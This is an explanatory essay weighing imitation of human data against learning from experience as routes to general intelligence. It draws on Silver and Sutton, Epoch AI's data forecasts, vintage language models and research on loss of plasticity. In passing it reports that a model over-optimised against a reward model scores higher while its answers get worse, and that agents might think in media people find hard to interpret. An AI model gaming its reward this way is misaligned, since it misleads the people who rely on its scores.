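# Learning from Experience or Imitating Human Data as the Route to General Intelligence

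## Training on human data and training on experience

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers think this training keeps a system near human ability, and that general intelligence (competence across the whole range of tasks people can do) requires a system that learns by acting and observing the results. Others think training on human writing can make a system much more capable than the people who produced the text, or at least that it is the best foundation for learning from experience.

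*Human data* is the text, recordings, demonstrations and ratings that people produce and a model trains on. *Experience* is the data that an agent (a system that chooses actions) generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Each kind of data has its own training methods, and developers train a modern language model with several of them in turn.

### Learning to predict text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The error, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm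 of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next in the training text. If that word is "all", the loss is 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct word slightly more probable. The text doesn't need to be labeled because it already contains the correct next words.

Researchers track progress by averaging this loss over text that the model has not trained on, a measure they call log-perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity on the company's main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. The loss will not reach zero, since that would mean predicting every token with certainty, and OpenAI does not know how low it can go.

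A model that has only been pretrained, called a *base model*, does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and remarks about the calendar, in text that resembled a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

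Part of the difference comes from fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. Pretraining and this kind of fine-tuning are both forms of *imitation learning*, which trains a system to reproduce the recorded choices of others. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. Lambert describes the fine-tuning update as per-token. It pushes the model towards the specific words of the example, and no step measures whether the response as a whole helped the person who asked.

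### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) centers on that measurement. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a learner that isn't told what to do and must discover by trial which actions earn the most reward. The opening chapter names four elements of such a system, all of which are present in a commuter's drive home.

Suppose she wants to get home quickly. Her *policy* is how she chooses what to do in each situation, such as taking the highway on dry days and the back road in rain. Her *reward* is the number that measures how well she did, here minus one for every minute on the road. Her *value function* is her running prediction of the reward still to come, in this case her guess at the minutes remaining. Her *world model* is her prediction of what will happen if she takes a given action, such as ending up behind farm traffic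 if she turns off at the next exit. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can learn by trial and error alone, without a world model.

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey. Twenty minutes in, she comes off the highway and expects 15 more. Ten minutes after that, she is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another ten. She gets home 43 minutes after leaving the office, so her guess at the highway exit was eight minutes short. She could wait until she is home to correct that guess, or she could correct it while she is behind the truck. By then ten minutes have passed since the exit and she expects ten more, so the guess of 15 should have been nearer 20. This second method, temporal-difference learning, lets an agent learn from a change in its own predictions before it knows the final outcome. Richard Sutton invented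 it, and it matters most where the outcome is years away.

A colleague could learn the route by imitation from just a log of her turns, without timing the trip or making guesses, but he would also copy her mistakes.

Conversation has no built-in measure of success, so developers who want to apply reinforcement learning (RL) to a language model need another source of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses in a way that predicts these choices. In the common form of this model, the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a score one point higher for A means about a 73% chance that people prefer A. The language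 model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This feedback applies to a whole response and can teach the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert explains that the score is only a proxy for what people want, so a model trained too hard against it earns higher scores while its responses get worse by people's actual preferences.

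Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the result, for example by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer. Researchers call these tasks "verifiable". If a model makes sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem and gets four right, training makes the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. If all sixteen fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so its ability before RL begins matters a good deal.

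Human data and experience overlap in practice. In RLHF, the model writes the responses, but the reward comes from human ratings. The essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* did most to popularise the contrast. In a footnote, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, acknowledge that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but people are part of what it experiences. Similarly, when a person bakes a cake from an assistant's recipe and reports that it was dry, the report is both human data and a consequence of what the assistant did. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), language agents learn from their own actions without an outside reward. This method beat pure imitation in every setting tested, and did as well or better with half the expert data. Weather measurements and protein structures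 belong to neither class, because they record what happened in the world, with no human choices to copy and no action by the model.

### One chess position, three players

Suppose that in a certain chess position, human players find the best move 70% of the time and blunder the other 30%. The best move wins 60% of games and the blunder wins 20%. A machine that plays the best move with probability *p* and the blunder otherwise wins with probability 0.2 + 0.4*p*. Its average loss in predicting the human moves is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

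| Probability of the best move | Loss on the human record (nats) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 40.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 48.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 56.0% |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 59.6% |

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the machine reproduces the human proportions, including the blunders. A machine that chooses the better move 90% of the time plays better chess but predicts people worse, so next-token training would push it back toward the human proportions. The 0.61 is a small example of OpenAI's unknown floor. Further training on this position can't reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from the players.

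A second machine learns from the results of its games. Its chance of winning rises with *p*, so training moves it towards playing the best move every time. In the usual set-up, the push on the imitator is proportional to 0.7 − *p* and vanishes once it matches the record. The push on the reward learner is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in winning chances, 0.4, and stays positive as long as the machine tries both moves. That product is 0.084 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.0004 at *p* = 0.001, about two hundred times smaller, because the machine then tries the good move too rarely to learn much about it. Starting from human play can therefore save a reward learner a great deal of time.

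The third player is an imitator with the same training and the same loss of 0.61, but it always plays the move it predicts people play most often. In this position that is the best move, so it wins 60% of its games and outplays the people it learned from. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding when a language model does it with words. They note that chatbots usually draw at random from the probabilities instead, often after a "temperature" setting has sharpened them. Halving the temperature here would raise the chance of playing the best move from 70% to about 84%.

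How well greedy imitation works depends on how many players find the best move. If only 30% do, the greedy imitator blunders every time and wins 20% of its games. An imitator that matches the human proportions wins 32%, while the reward learner still approaches 60%. If no recorded player ever found the move, an imitator could find it only by generalizing from other positions. The reward learner, however, must be able to play the games out, and winning must be what we actually want from it. Both conditions are easy to meet in chess but not in medical advice.

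### Three claims and the meaning of "human level"

Much of the quarrel runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

The *ceiling claim* is that training on human data alone cannot take a system far past human ability. Silver and Sutton write that imitation "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". Others have dropped the "likely". *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their users' refinements, treats it as background fact that agents are limited to the capabilities of their demonstrators. The greedy chess player is a small counterexample to that wording, though it only plays moves that most people already knew.

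According to the *necessity claim*, general intelligence requires reinforcement learning from experience. The claim has its roots in Sutton and Barto, who write that in "uncharted territory", where nobody can provide examples of correct behaviour, an agent must be able to learn from its own experience. One can accept the ceiling claim but reject this one. If general intelligence means doing what people can do, it may be below the ceiling, and imitation alone might achieve it.

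The *starting-point claim* is an engineering claim that a language model is the wrong base on which to add learning from experience. Sutton made it in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He argued that a system without a goal has no sense of better or worse, and that beginning from one is "starting in the wrong place". Patel answered that imitation gives a model a prior, a stock of reasonable first attempts, and that reward can then reinforce the ones that succeed. He largely agreed with Sutton that learning from experience is necessary, and granted that most of the computing in future systems would go into it.

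A system that learned only from human data and far surpassed people would refute the ceiling claim. The leading language models are hard to use as a test of this claim because their developers also trained them with RL. Testing the starting-point claim requires comparing two designs, because the success of one does not settle it.

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical person, of the best expert, or of the whole human record, which is everything people have found out and written down. Silver and Sutton's essay uses all three standards. They accept that imitation reproduces many abilities "to a competent level", look forward to capabilities beyond those of "any human", and say that agents under human-centred training "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". These standards are far apart. Nobody has read all of medicine, so a system that had absorbed the written record and could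 use it well would surpass every living doctor without containing one new fact. In the chess position, a player who blunders 30% of the time is typical, one who never blunders there matches the best expert, and a strong move that nobody has recorded lies outside the record. A test with known answers can rank a system against ordinary people or specialists, but to show that it has gone past the record, the system has to produce something correct that nobody had before.

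## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" came out in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter in *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book. It is eight pages long and contains no experiments. Silver and Sutton argue for a ceiling at several points in the text, and their argument has four premises.

1. Good human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the sources that could still improve a strong system, or soon will.
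2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so no existing data contains them.
3. People who rate a system's answers cannot reward a strategy whose merits they do not see, so training on their ratings will not lead the system to it.
4. A model that learns from the thought of an age inherits the errors of that age, and it needs contact with the world to find them.

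Together, the premises support the chapter's claim that human data limits what imitation "in isolation" can achieve. Doubling the world's stock of text would postpone the shortage, but the other three problems would remain.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to 2028.

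The revised estimate starts from Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for error in each figure gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much web text is junk, and only an estimated 10% to 40% of it is worth training on. But a model can train on the same text several times, which is treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

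The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The 80% interval for that date runs from 2026 to 2032. The date depends partly on how much text developers use to train each model. They often train a small model on more than would be most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. If they use five times the efficient amount, the text runs out by 2027, and if they use a hundred times, by 2025.

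Two findings about training pushed the forecast date back by four years. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and this finding raised the estimated stock of useful text about fivefold. Training on the same text repeatedly also does little harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The date could move again because the amount of useful text depends on what developers know how to do with it.

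Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* similarly forecasts that training runs could use all public human text before 2030. Epoch AI does not expect data as a whole to run out. Images and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, although the conversion into tokens is rough and the benefit to a model's abilities is uncertain. Models can also generate data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on an estimated tens of millions of tokens of checkable human-made material, and the model produced trillions of tokens during training.

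Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to outgrow "any static procedure" for generating synthetic data, such as having a fixed model rewrite web pages. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake". But R1 generated its trillions of tokens by attempting problems and getting feedback on which attempts were right, so those tokens count as experience. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that the shift to experience has begun. Much of what Epoch AI proposes to relieve the data shortage is a limited form of what Silver and Sutton recommend.

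They also write that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. Epoch AI found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model trained at a larger scale than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. Across many models, scores on that test had been rising about 14% for each tenfold increase in computing, so GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. A developer paying for the computing could still reasonably call this slowing, because each equal gain takes ten times as much computing as the last.

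If the text ran out, developers could still train larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's calculation suggests the gains would match those from up to about a hundredfold increase in computing before levelling off.

In a 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver called human data "a kind of fossil fuel that has provided an amazing shortcut" and compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. The comparison is loose because training does not destroy text, but it fits in that a model gains less from each additional pass of training on the same text.

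### Discoveries that nobody has recorded

Existing data almost by definition does not contain undiscovered theorems. It is harder to know whether a system could reach them from what the data does contain.

Whether existing human data contains enough information for a new discovery depends on the kind of discovery, and Silver and Sutton list different kinds together. A new theorem follows from axioms and results already in textbooks, so a system that fails to find it has all the information it needs but lacks a good enough search. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that they give as an example, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more without measuring anything in the physical world. For a new drug, nothing in the medical literature settles whether an untried compound will help patients, so someone has to run a trial.

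Human scientists also learn most of what they know from the existing record. A doctoral student spends years reading other people's work and then writes something new. Silver and Sutton would answer that the student also tests ideas and finds out which ones fail. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the reason for the ceiling. The absence of future discoveries from the record doesn't by itself limit a system that learns from it. The limit would have to come from an inability to tell good new ideas from bad ones.

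### What a rater can recognise

Silver and Sutton object to RLHF, in which people's preferences supply the reward, because people judge a response before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that this "usually" leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", since the system cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

If training on human ratings sets a ceiling, it lies at what people can recognise as good, which is often well above what they can do themselves. A reader who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line. A doctor comparing two treatment plans has a harder task, because the better plan may look wrong until patients have followed it for a year. If the doctor rates that plan lower, training steers the model away from it, however often the model proposes it.

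The word "usually" matters because the objection is strong when the quality of an action shows only in its outcome, but weak when an expert can check the work directly. The objection also applies only to rewards based on a human rater's judgment, which Silver and Sutton propose replacing with grounded rewards, measured from what happens after the action.

### Errors inherited from an age

Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human thought inherits the errors of its time. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 1,000 years ago by God. A system from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. They argue that people moved past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without testing its ideas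 against the world, they write, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver told WIRED that a language model released in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat would remain a flat-Earther, even if it kept improving its own code, unless it could interact with the world.

This example has some force for next-token training. If nearly every book says the Earth is flat, a model lowers its loss by predicting that the next book will say so too. Like the imitator in the chess position, it learns what people say, including their mistakes. But a flat-Earth library could also hold sailors' reports of ships sinking below the horizon and astronomers' drawings of the curved shadow on the moon during an eclipse. Greek philosophers used evidence of that sort to argue that the Earth is round. A model trained on this library would say by default that the Earth is flat,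 but if it could reason well, it might find the contradiction from the library alone.

Researchers have begun to build real versions of Silver's model. The largest described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call such systems "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

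Talkie's answers reflect the text it was trained on. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Silver and Sutton would predict this, but it is weak support for their remedy of learning from experience, because plenty of people in 1930 also expected no second war even though they had spent their whole lives interacting with the world.

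*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a more general comparison of how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. It measures this in bits per byte, which is related to the log-perplexity that developers track, and lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | Text ends | Error before cutoff | Error after cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
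| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

Every model does worse on text written after its training data, and the modern Llama model gets worse by about as much as talkie. But the error has several sources, including the new words, names and habits of style in later text. A model can assign a low probability to the word "television" without having learned anything false.

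### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would separate these things. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. In remarks quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he described the missing ability as inventing conjectures rather than only proving existing ones, and asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go.

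General relativity is a good test of the claim about inherited error. A library from 1911 already held special relativity, Einstein's early attempts to extend it to gravity, and records of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein reached general relativity mostly by thinking about results that other people had collected. If a system that had only read that library also reached it, this would show that moving past the physics of its day did not require experience of its own. Silver and Sutton could reply that Einstein's thinking drew on a lifetime of acting in the world, and that physicists still needed new observations to find out whether he was right.

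Hassabis's wording allows the system to learn by methods other than imitation. A system that read the texts available in 1911 and then practised on physics problems with known answers could pass his test without disproving the claim that human data sets a ceiling.

Keeping later knowledge out of the test is also hard. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to behave as if it knew nothing after 1911 does not work reliably, especially where later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. The model has to learn from old text from the start. Transcribing that text is also a risk, because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts when they read scanned pages. Talkie's developers used conventional character recognition instead.

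Size is a bigger obstacle. Talkie's 260 billion tokens are about a fortieth of the 10 trillion in the largest training sets that Villalobos and colleagues counted. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models represent the past. Talkie's base model led in every category when models were scored on the probability they gave to the possible answers, and some modern models did worse than chance because they gave authentic old phrasing a low probability. But talkie's chat version got 22.6 on a separate score for knowledge, which suggests how much its smaller training set limits it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got 25.5 with 7 billion parameters and 50.2 with 72 billion, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.2.

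A model with such poor knowledge of its own period is unlikely to rediscover relativity, and we would learn little about imitation from its failure. The scores also do not measure how a vintage model responds to evidence against its period's beliefs, which matters most in the flat-Earth example.

### What follows for systems that mix methods

Silver and Sutton's phrase "in isolation" limits their conclusion to systems that only imitate, and developers no longer build their leading language models that way. Each premise applies differently to a system that imitates first and then learns from results.

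The shortage of text matters less to such a system if it has tasks that a program can check, as R1's figures show. It could also prove new theorems if it can test its own attempts. The objection about raters still applies wherever people's judgements supply the reward, and it applies in full to a chat model tuned only on human preferences. Silver and Sutton's claim that agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" describes human-rated reinforcement learning, though they state it without that qualification. It does not fit a model that learns from running code.

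Inherited error is the least settled case. A language model with access to a laboratory database can read a measurement that contradicts its training text. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include this. In a footnote, they allow that an agent may adapt "by any means", including by responding to feedback in its context (the text it is currently working from) without changing its weights. By that definition, a chatbot that runs an experiment, reads the result and changes its plan is already learning from experience in a small way. They object that little or nothing usually carries over from one conversation to the next, so the same model starts the next conversation with the same error.

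### The proposal

To address this, they want agents to learn continuously from long *streams* of experience that last months or years. A health assistant connected to a person's wearable devices could follow sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its advice as trends emerged. In a long stream, an agent can also take a step that does no good at first, or even some harm, because it serves a later goal. A system judged only on its next answer has no reason to do that.

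The agents would also act and observe much more widely than today's assistants, which mostly exchange text with a user. Silver and Sutton describe agents that operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, run code, monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. They expect this exploration to produce strategies that might never occur to a person.

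The third change is planning with a learned world model. Suppose the health assistant is choosing between recommending a local gym and a podcast about health. Its world model predicts how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say about it. The assistant picks the option with the better predicted outcome, observes what happens, and corrects the model where it was wrong. They propose this as a way to correct errors inherited from human data. If the assistant had learned popular but useless health advice, it would predict an improvement, see none, and revise its model.

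A language model can in principle carry out any computation by writing out intermediate steps, but they also consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for an agent's thinking, and they expect agents to discover better ones. They acknowledge that people may find such agents harder to interpret.

The main practical difficulty with learning from experience is time. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a science agent whose reward depends on measured carbon dioxide levels. The agent would wait years to learn whether a policy had helped, and would then have to separate its own effect from everyone else's. Temporal-difference learning, the method the driver used behind the truck, shortens the wait, but only if the agent's intermediate predictions are good. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent can't learn from physical experience faster than the experience happens.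 They count this as a possible safety benefit, a "natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself.

In the 2025 chapter they presented this as an extension of current AI, writing that today's technology was already a powerful enough foundation with the right algorithms. By 2026 Silver had taken a harder line, telling WIRED that he expects the attempt to build superintelligence out of language models to fail and that he wanted a laboratory that was not "a corner of another place dedicated to LLMs". His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to put agents in simulations where they would learn to achieve goals and work with one another. He declined to describe the simulations in detail.

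A simulation can run far faster than the world, so an agent could gain experience in less time. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations against the real world. This counts against relying on simulation. A simulator also contains its builders' beliefs. This does no harm in chess, because the rules fully define the game. But an agent in a simulated hospital could practise for a very long time and still learn only how the programmers think patients respond.

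## The claim that language models are a dead end

Silver and Sutton's chapter left room for language models. Five months later, in his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton took a harder position, the starting-point claim, which holds that adding learning from experience to a language model would not be enough. He has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He argues that language models lack a world model, a goal and the capacity to be surprised, and he also bases his case on his reading of the history of AI.

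### What people say and what happens

Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. His idea of a world model includes physics and everyday knowledge, such as how to get from California to Edmonton. An agent builds one by acting and observing the result. A language model learns from records of situations and what people did in them, and Sutton doesn't think it can build a world model by copying people who have one.

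Patel objected that no system could predict trillions of tokens of text without a world model. He has a point, because much of what people write describes events. If the next sentence of a travel diary is about whether the writer caught her connecting flight, a model that has learned how long it takes to cross the airport will predict it better.

In its stronger form, Sutton's argument is that reading teaches a system which events go together, while an agent needs to know what its own actions would cause. Suppose hospital notes show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, because doctors give it only to the sickest. A model that predicts the notes perfectly will associate the drug with death. An agent deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know whether the same patient would do better with it or without it. A good clinical trial in the training data could answer that,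 but without one the agent might have to try the drug to find out.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel concedes that developers don't specifically train language models to predict the effects of their own actions. He thinks this doesn't rule out a world model, which should be defined by the abilities it gives rather than the process that builds it. *General agents need world models* (2025) gives this some mathematical support. It proves that if an agent can competently pursue a wide range of goals, one can recover a world model from its policy and goals, however it learned. The proof doesn't show whether any particular language model is that competent. Patel's reply answers Sutton's claim that mimicry gives no world model at all, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the hospital example for a system that has learned only from text.

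Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also considers language models a dead end, but for a different reason. He thinks text captures too little of the physical world, and that machines should learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it, for instance through video, and then use what they have learned to plan. He gives reward a much smaller role than Sutton does. Training on more video and sensor data would therefore address some of LeCun's objection but little of Sutton's, since a system cannot influence a recording it watches. The Tech reports that LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory pursuing alternatives to language models. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, both men believe that the scaling laws behind earlier gains have broken down. The GPT-4.5 result was roughly on trend,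 which is evidence against that belief, but neither man's main argument depends on it.

### Goals and ground truth

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal because the prediction has no effect on the tokens that arrive.

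Sutton used the same point to reject Patel's idea of the language model as a prior, meaning an initial belief about what is true. He argued that nothing defines the right thing to say in a conversation, so a language model's beliefs aren't initial beliefs about anything, and no later event can correct them. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so the agent can check a person's advice, and that advice can serve as prior knowledge.

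Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system has the goal of finding the proof. But he said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

That answer considerably weakens the claim that language models are a dead end. If developers can add a goal after pretraining in mathematics, then lacking one during pretraining doesn't rule language models out, and the remaining question is whether developers can supply goals and accurate feedback in other fields. The argument about priors has a similar gap. A system needs a truth to test a prior against when it uses the prior, but not when it acquires it. The imitator in the chess position had learned nothing about winning, yet its habits gave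 a useful head start to a system learning from reward.

In his essay, Patel replies that imitation can be described as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, where the reward is the accuracy of the prediction. The description is workable, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the reward still measures agreement with a person. Patel accepts this and says it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurizing milk to stop heating it because customers want it cold.

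By June 2026 Sutton was arguing that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In mathematics and programming, another program can evaluate them. Sutton's objection is harder to answer for a business plan or a theory of history, where no such check exists.

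### Surprise, and learning that lasts

Sutton's third complaint is that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and don't adjust when a user responds unexpectedly. Patel answered that predicting the next token and updating on the error is surprise in the plainest sense. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond.

They were describing different stages. During pretraining, a model adjusts after every error, but its data is a fixed record that doesn't respond to it. During use, it gets responses from the world, such as a user's reply or a program's error message, but its weights no longer change. Its behaviour can still change within the context. Patel gave the example of a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, notices that it is wrong and starts again with another. This counts as learning under Silver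 and Sutton's own footnote, which allows an agent to adapt without changing its weights. By that standard, Sutton's statement to Patel that the models don't change is too strong.

The model normally loses what it picks up this way when the context ends, and his critics largely agree with him on this. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that current models lack *continual learning*, the ability to learn during use and retain what they learn. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

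Patel's essay supports Sutton's case by arguing that language models learn inefficiently. Developers use most of a language model's computing to run it, and it learns nothing while running. Even in training, reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, knowing whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.8 bits of information, though the attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. An agent that also learned to predict the results of its actions, such as error messages and client complaints, would learn far more from the same attempt. Sutton assigns this prediction to the world model, which learns from everything the agent observes, not just from reward.

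*Agent Learning via Early Experience* suggests that language models can use this richer signal, at least in training, because its agents improved by learning from their own actions without an outside reward. To let models keep learning this way in use, Patel suggests giving a model fine-tuning as a tool, so that it decides when to train itself on what it has seen, and using reinforcement learning to reward it for doing this well. He has heard from researchers that the simplest version, fine-tuning on every token observed, works poorly, and he calls himself "genuinely agnostic" about the rest. He is hopeful more generally because in-context learning emerged from training on long sequences, though nobody designed it, and something similar might emerge across contexts. *Echo*, whose agents learn from their users' refinements, is a related attempt. Those who reply this way accept that Sutton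 has found a real gap and dispute only whether closing it requires a different starting point.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton believes the gap is permanent for any system that stops learning when people start using it. He and Khurram Javed base this on the big world hypothesis. As Javed explains it in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function. Sutton argued at MIT that this holds even without the physical world, because the other minds an agent has to deal with are as complex as its own.

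For example, a courier who can remember only fifty streets in a city of ten thousand would do better to remember the streets around her current route, and forget them when the route moves, than to memorize the fifty busiest and never change them. No fixed selection does as well, so she gains from continuing to learn even though the city never changes.

*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper, tries to state the hypothesis more rigorously. Earlier formal versions imposed a limit on the agent, like the courier's fifty streets. Such a limit can be arbitrary, and it makes it hard to study what happens as agents gain capacity. The paper instead makes the agent part of its environment, so it is constrained whatever its capacity.

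When Patel asked how an AI would pick up what a new employee learns on the job, Sutton based his answer on this hypothesis. He said the dream behind language models is to teach the agent everything beforehand. But nobody can teach it in advance what a particular client likes, as opposed to what clients like on average.

I find this convincing as an argument for continual learning, but much less convincing as an argument against language models. A person who starts a new job also arrives with years of general education, and that education isn't a mistake just because the world is big.

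### Why networks stop learning

Continual learning is also hard to build, for two reasons. In *catastrophic forgetting*, training a network on new material damages what it learned earlier. In *loss of plasticity*, the network gradually becomes unable to learn new material. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-authored, demonstrated the second problem.

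Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They formed pairs from 1,000 classes of object, such as cats and houses, and trained each network to tell one pair apart after another. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was losing its ability to learn. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

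The problem also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps it failed every episode, and most of the artificial neurons in its network had gone dormant.

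The remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on how strongly the unit fires and how large its outgoing weights are. Periodically, it picks the least useful unit and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also protects the unit from replacement for a while so it has time to become useful. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. The network kept its ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the ant kept improving.

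Simpler methods also helped. A standard penalty on large weights preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, though it worked less well for the ant. The networks were small because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. In a side experiment with handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't establish that. When Dohare and colleagues added new image classes, they kept training the network on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the results.

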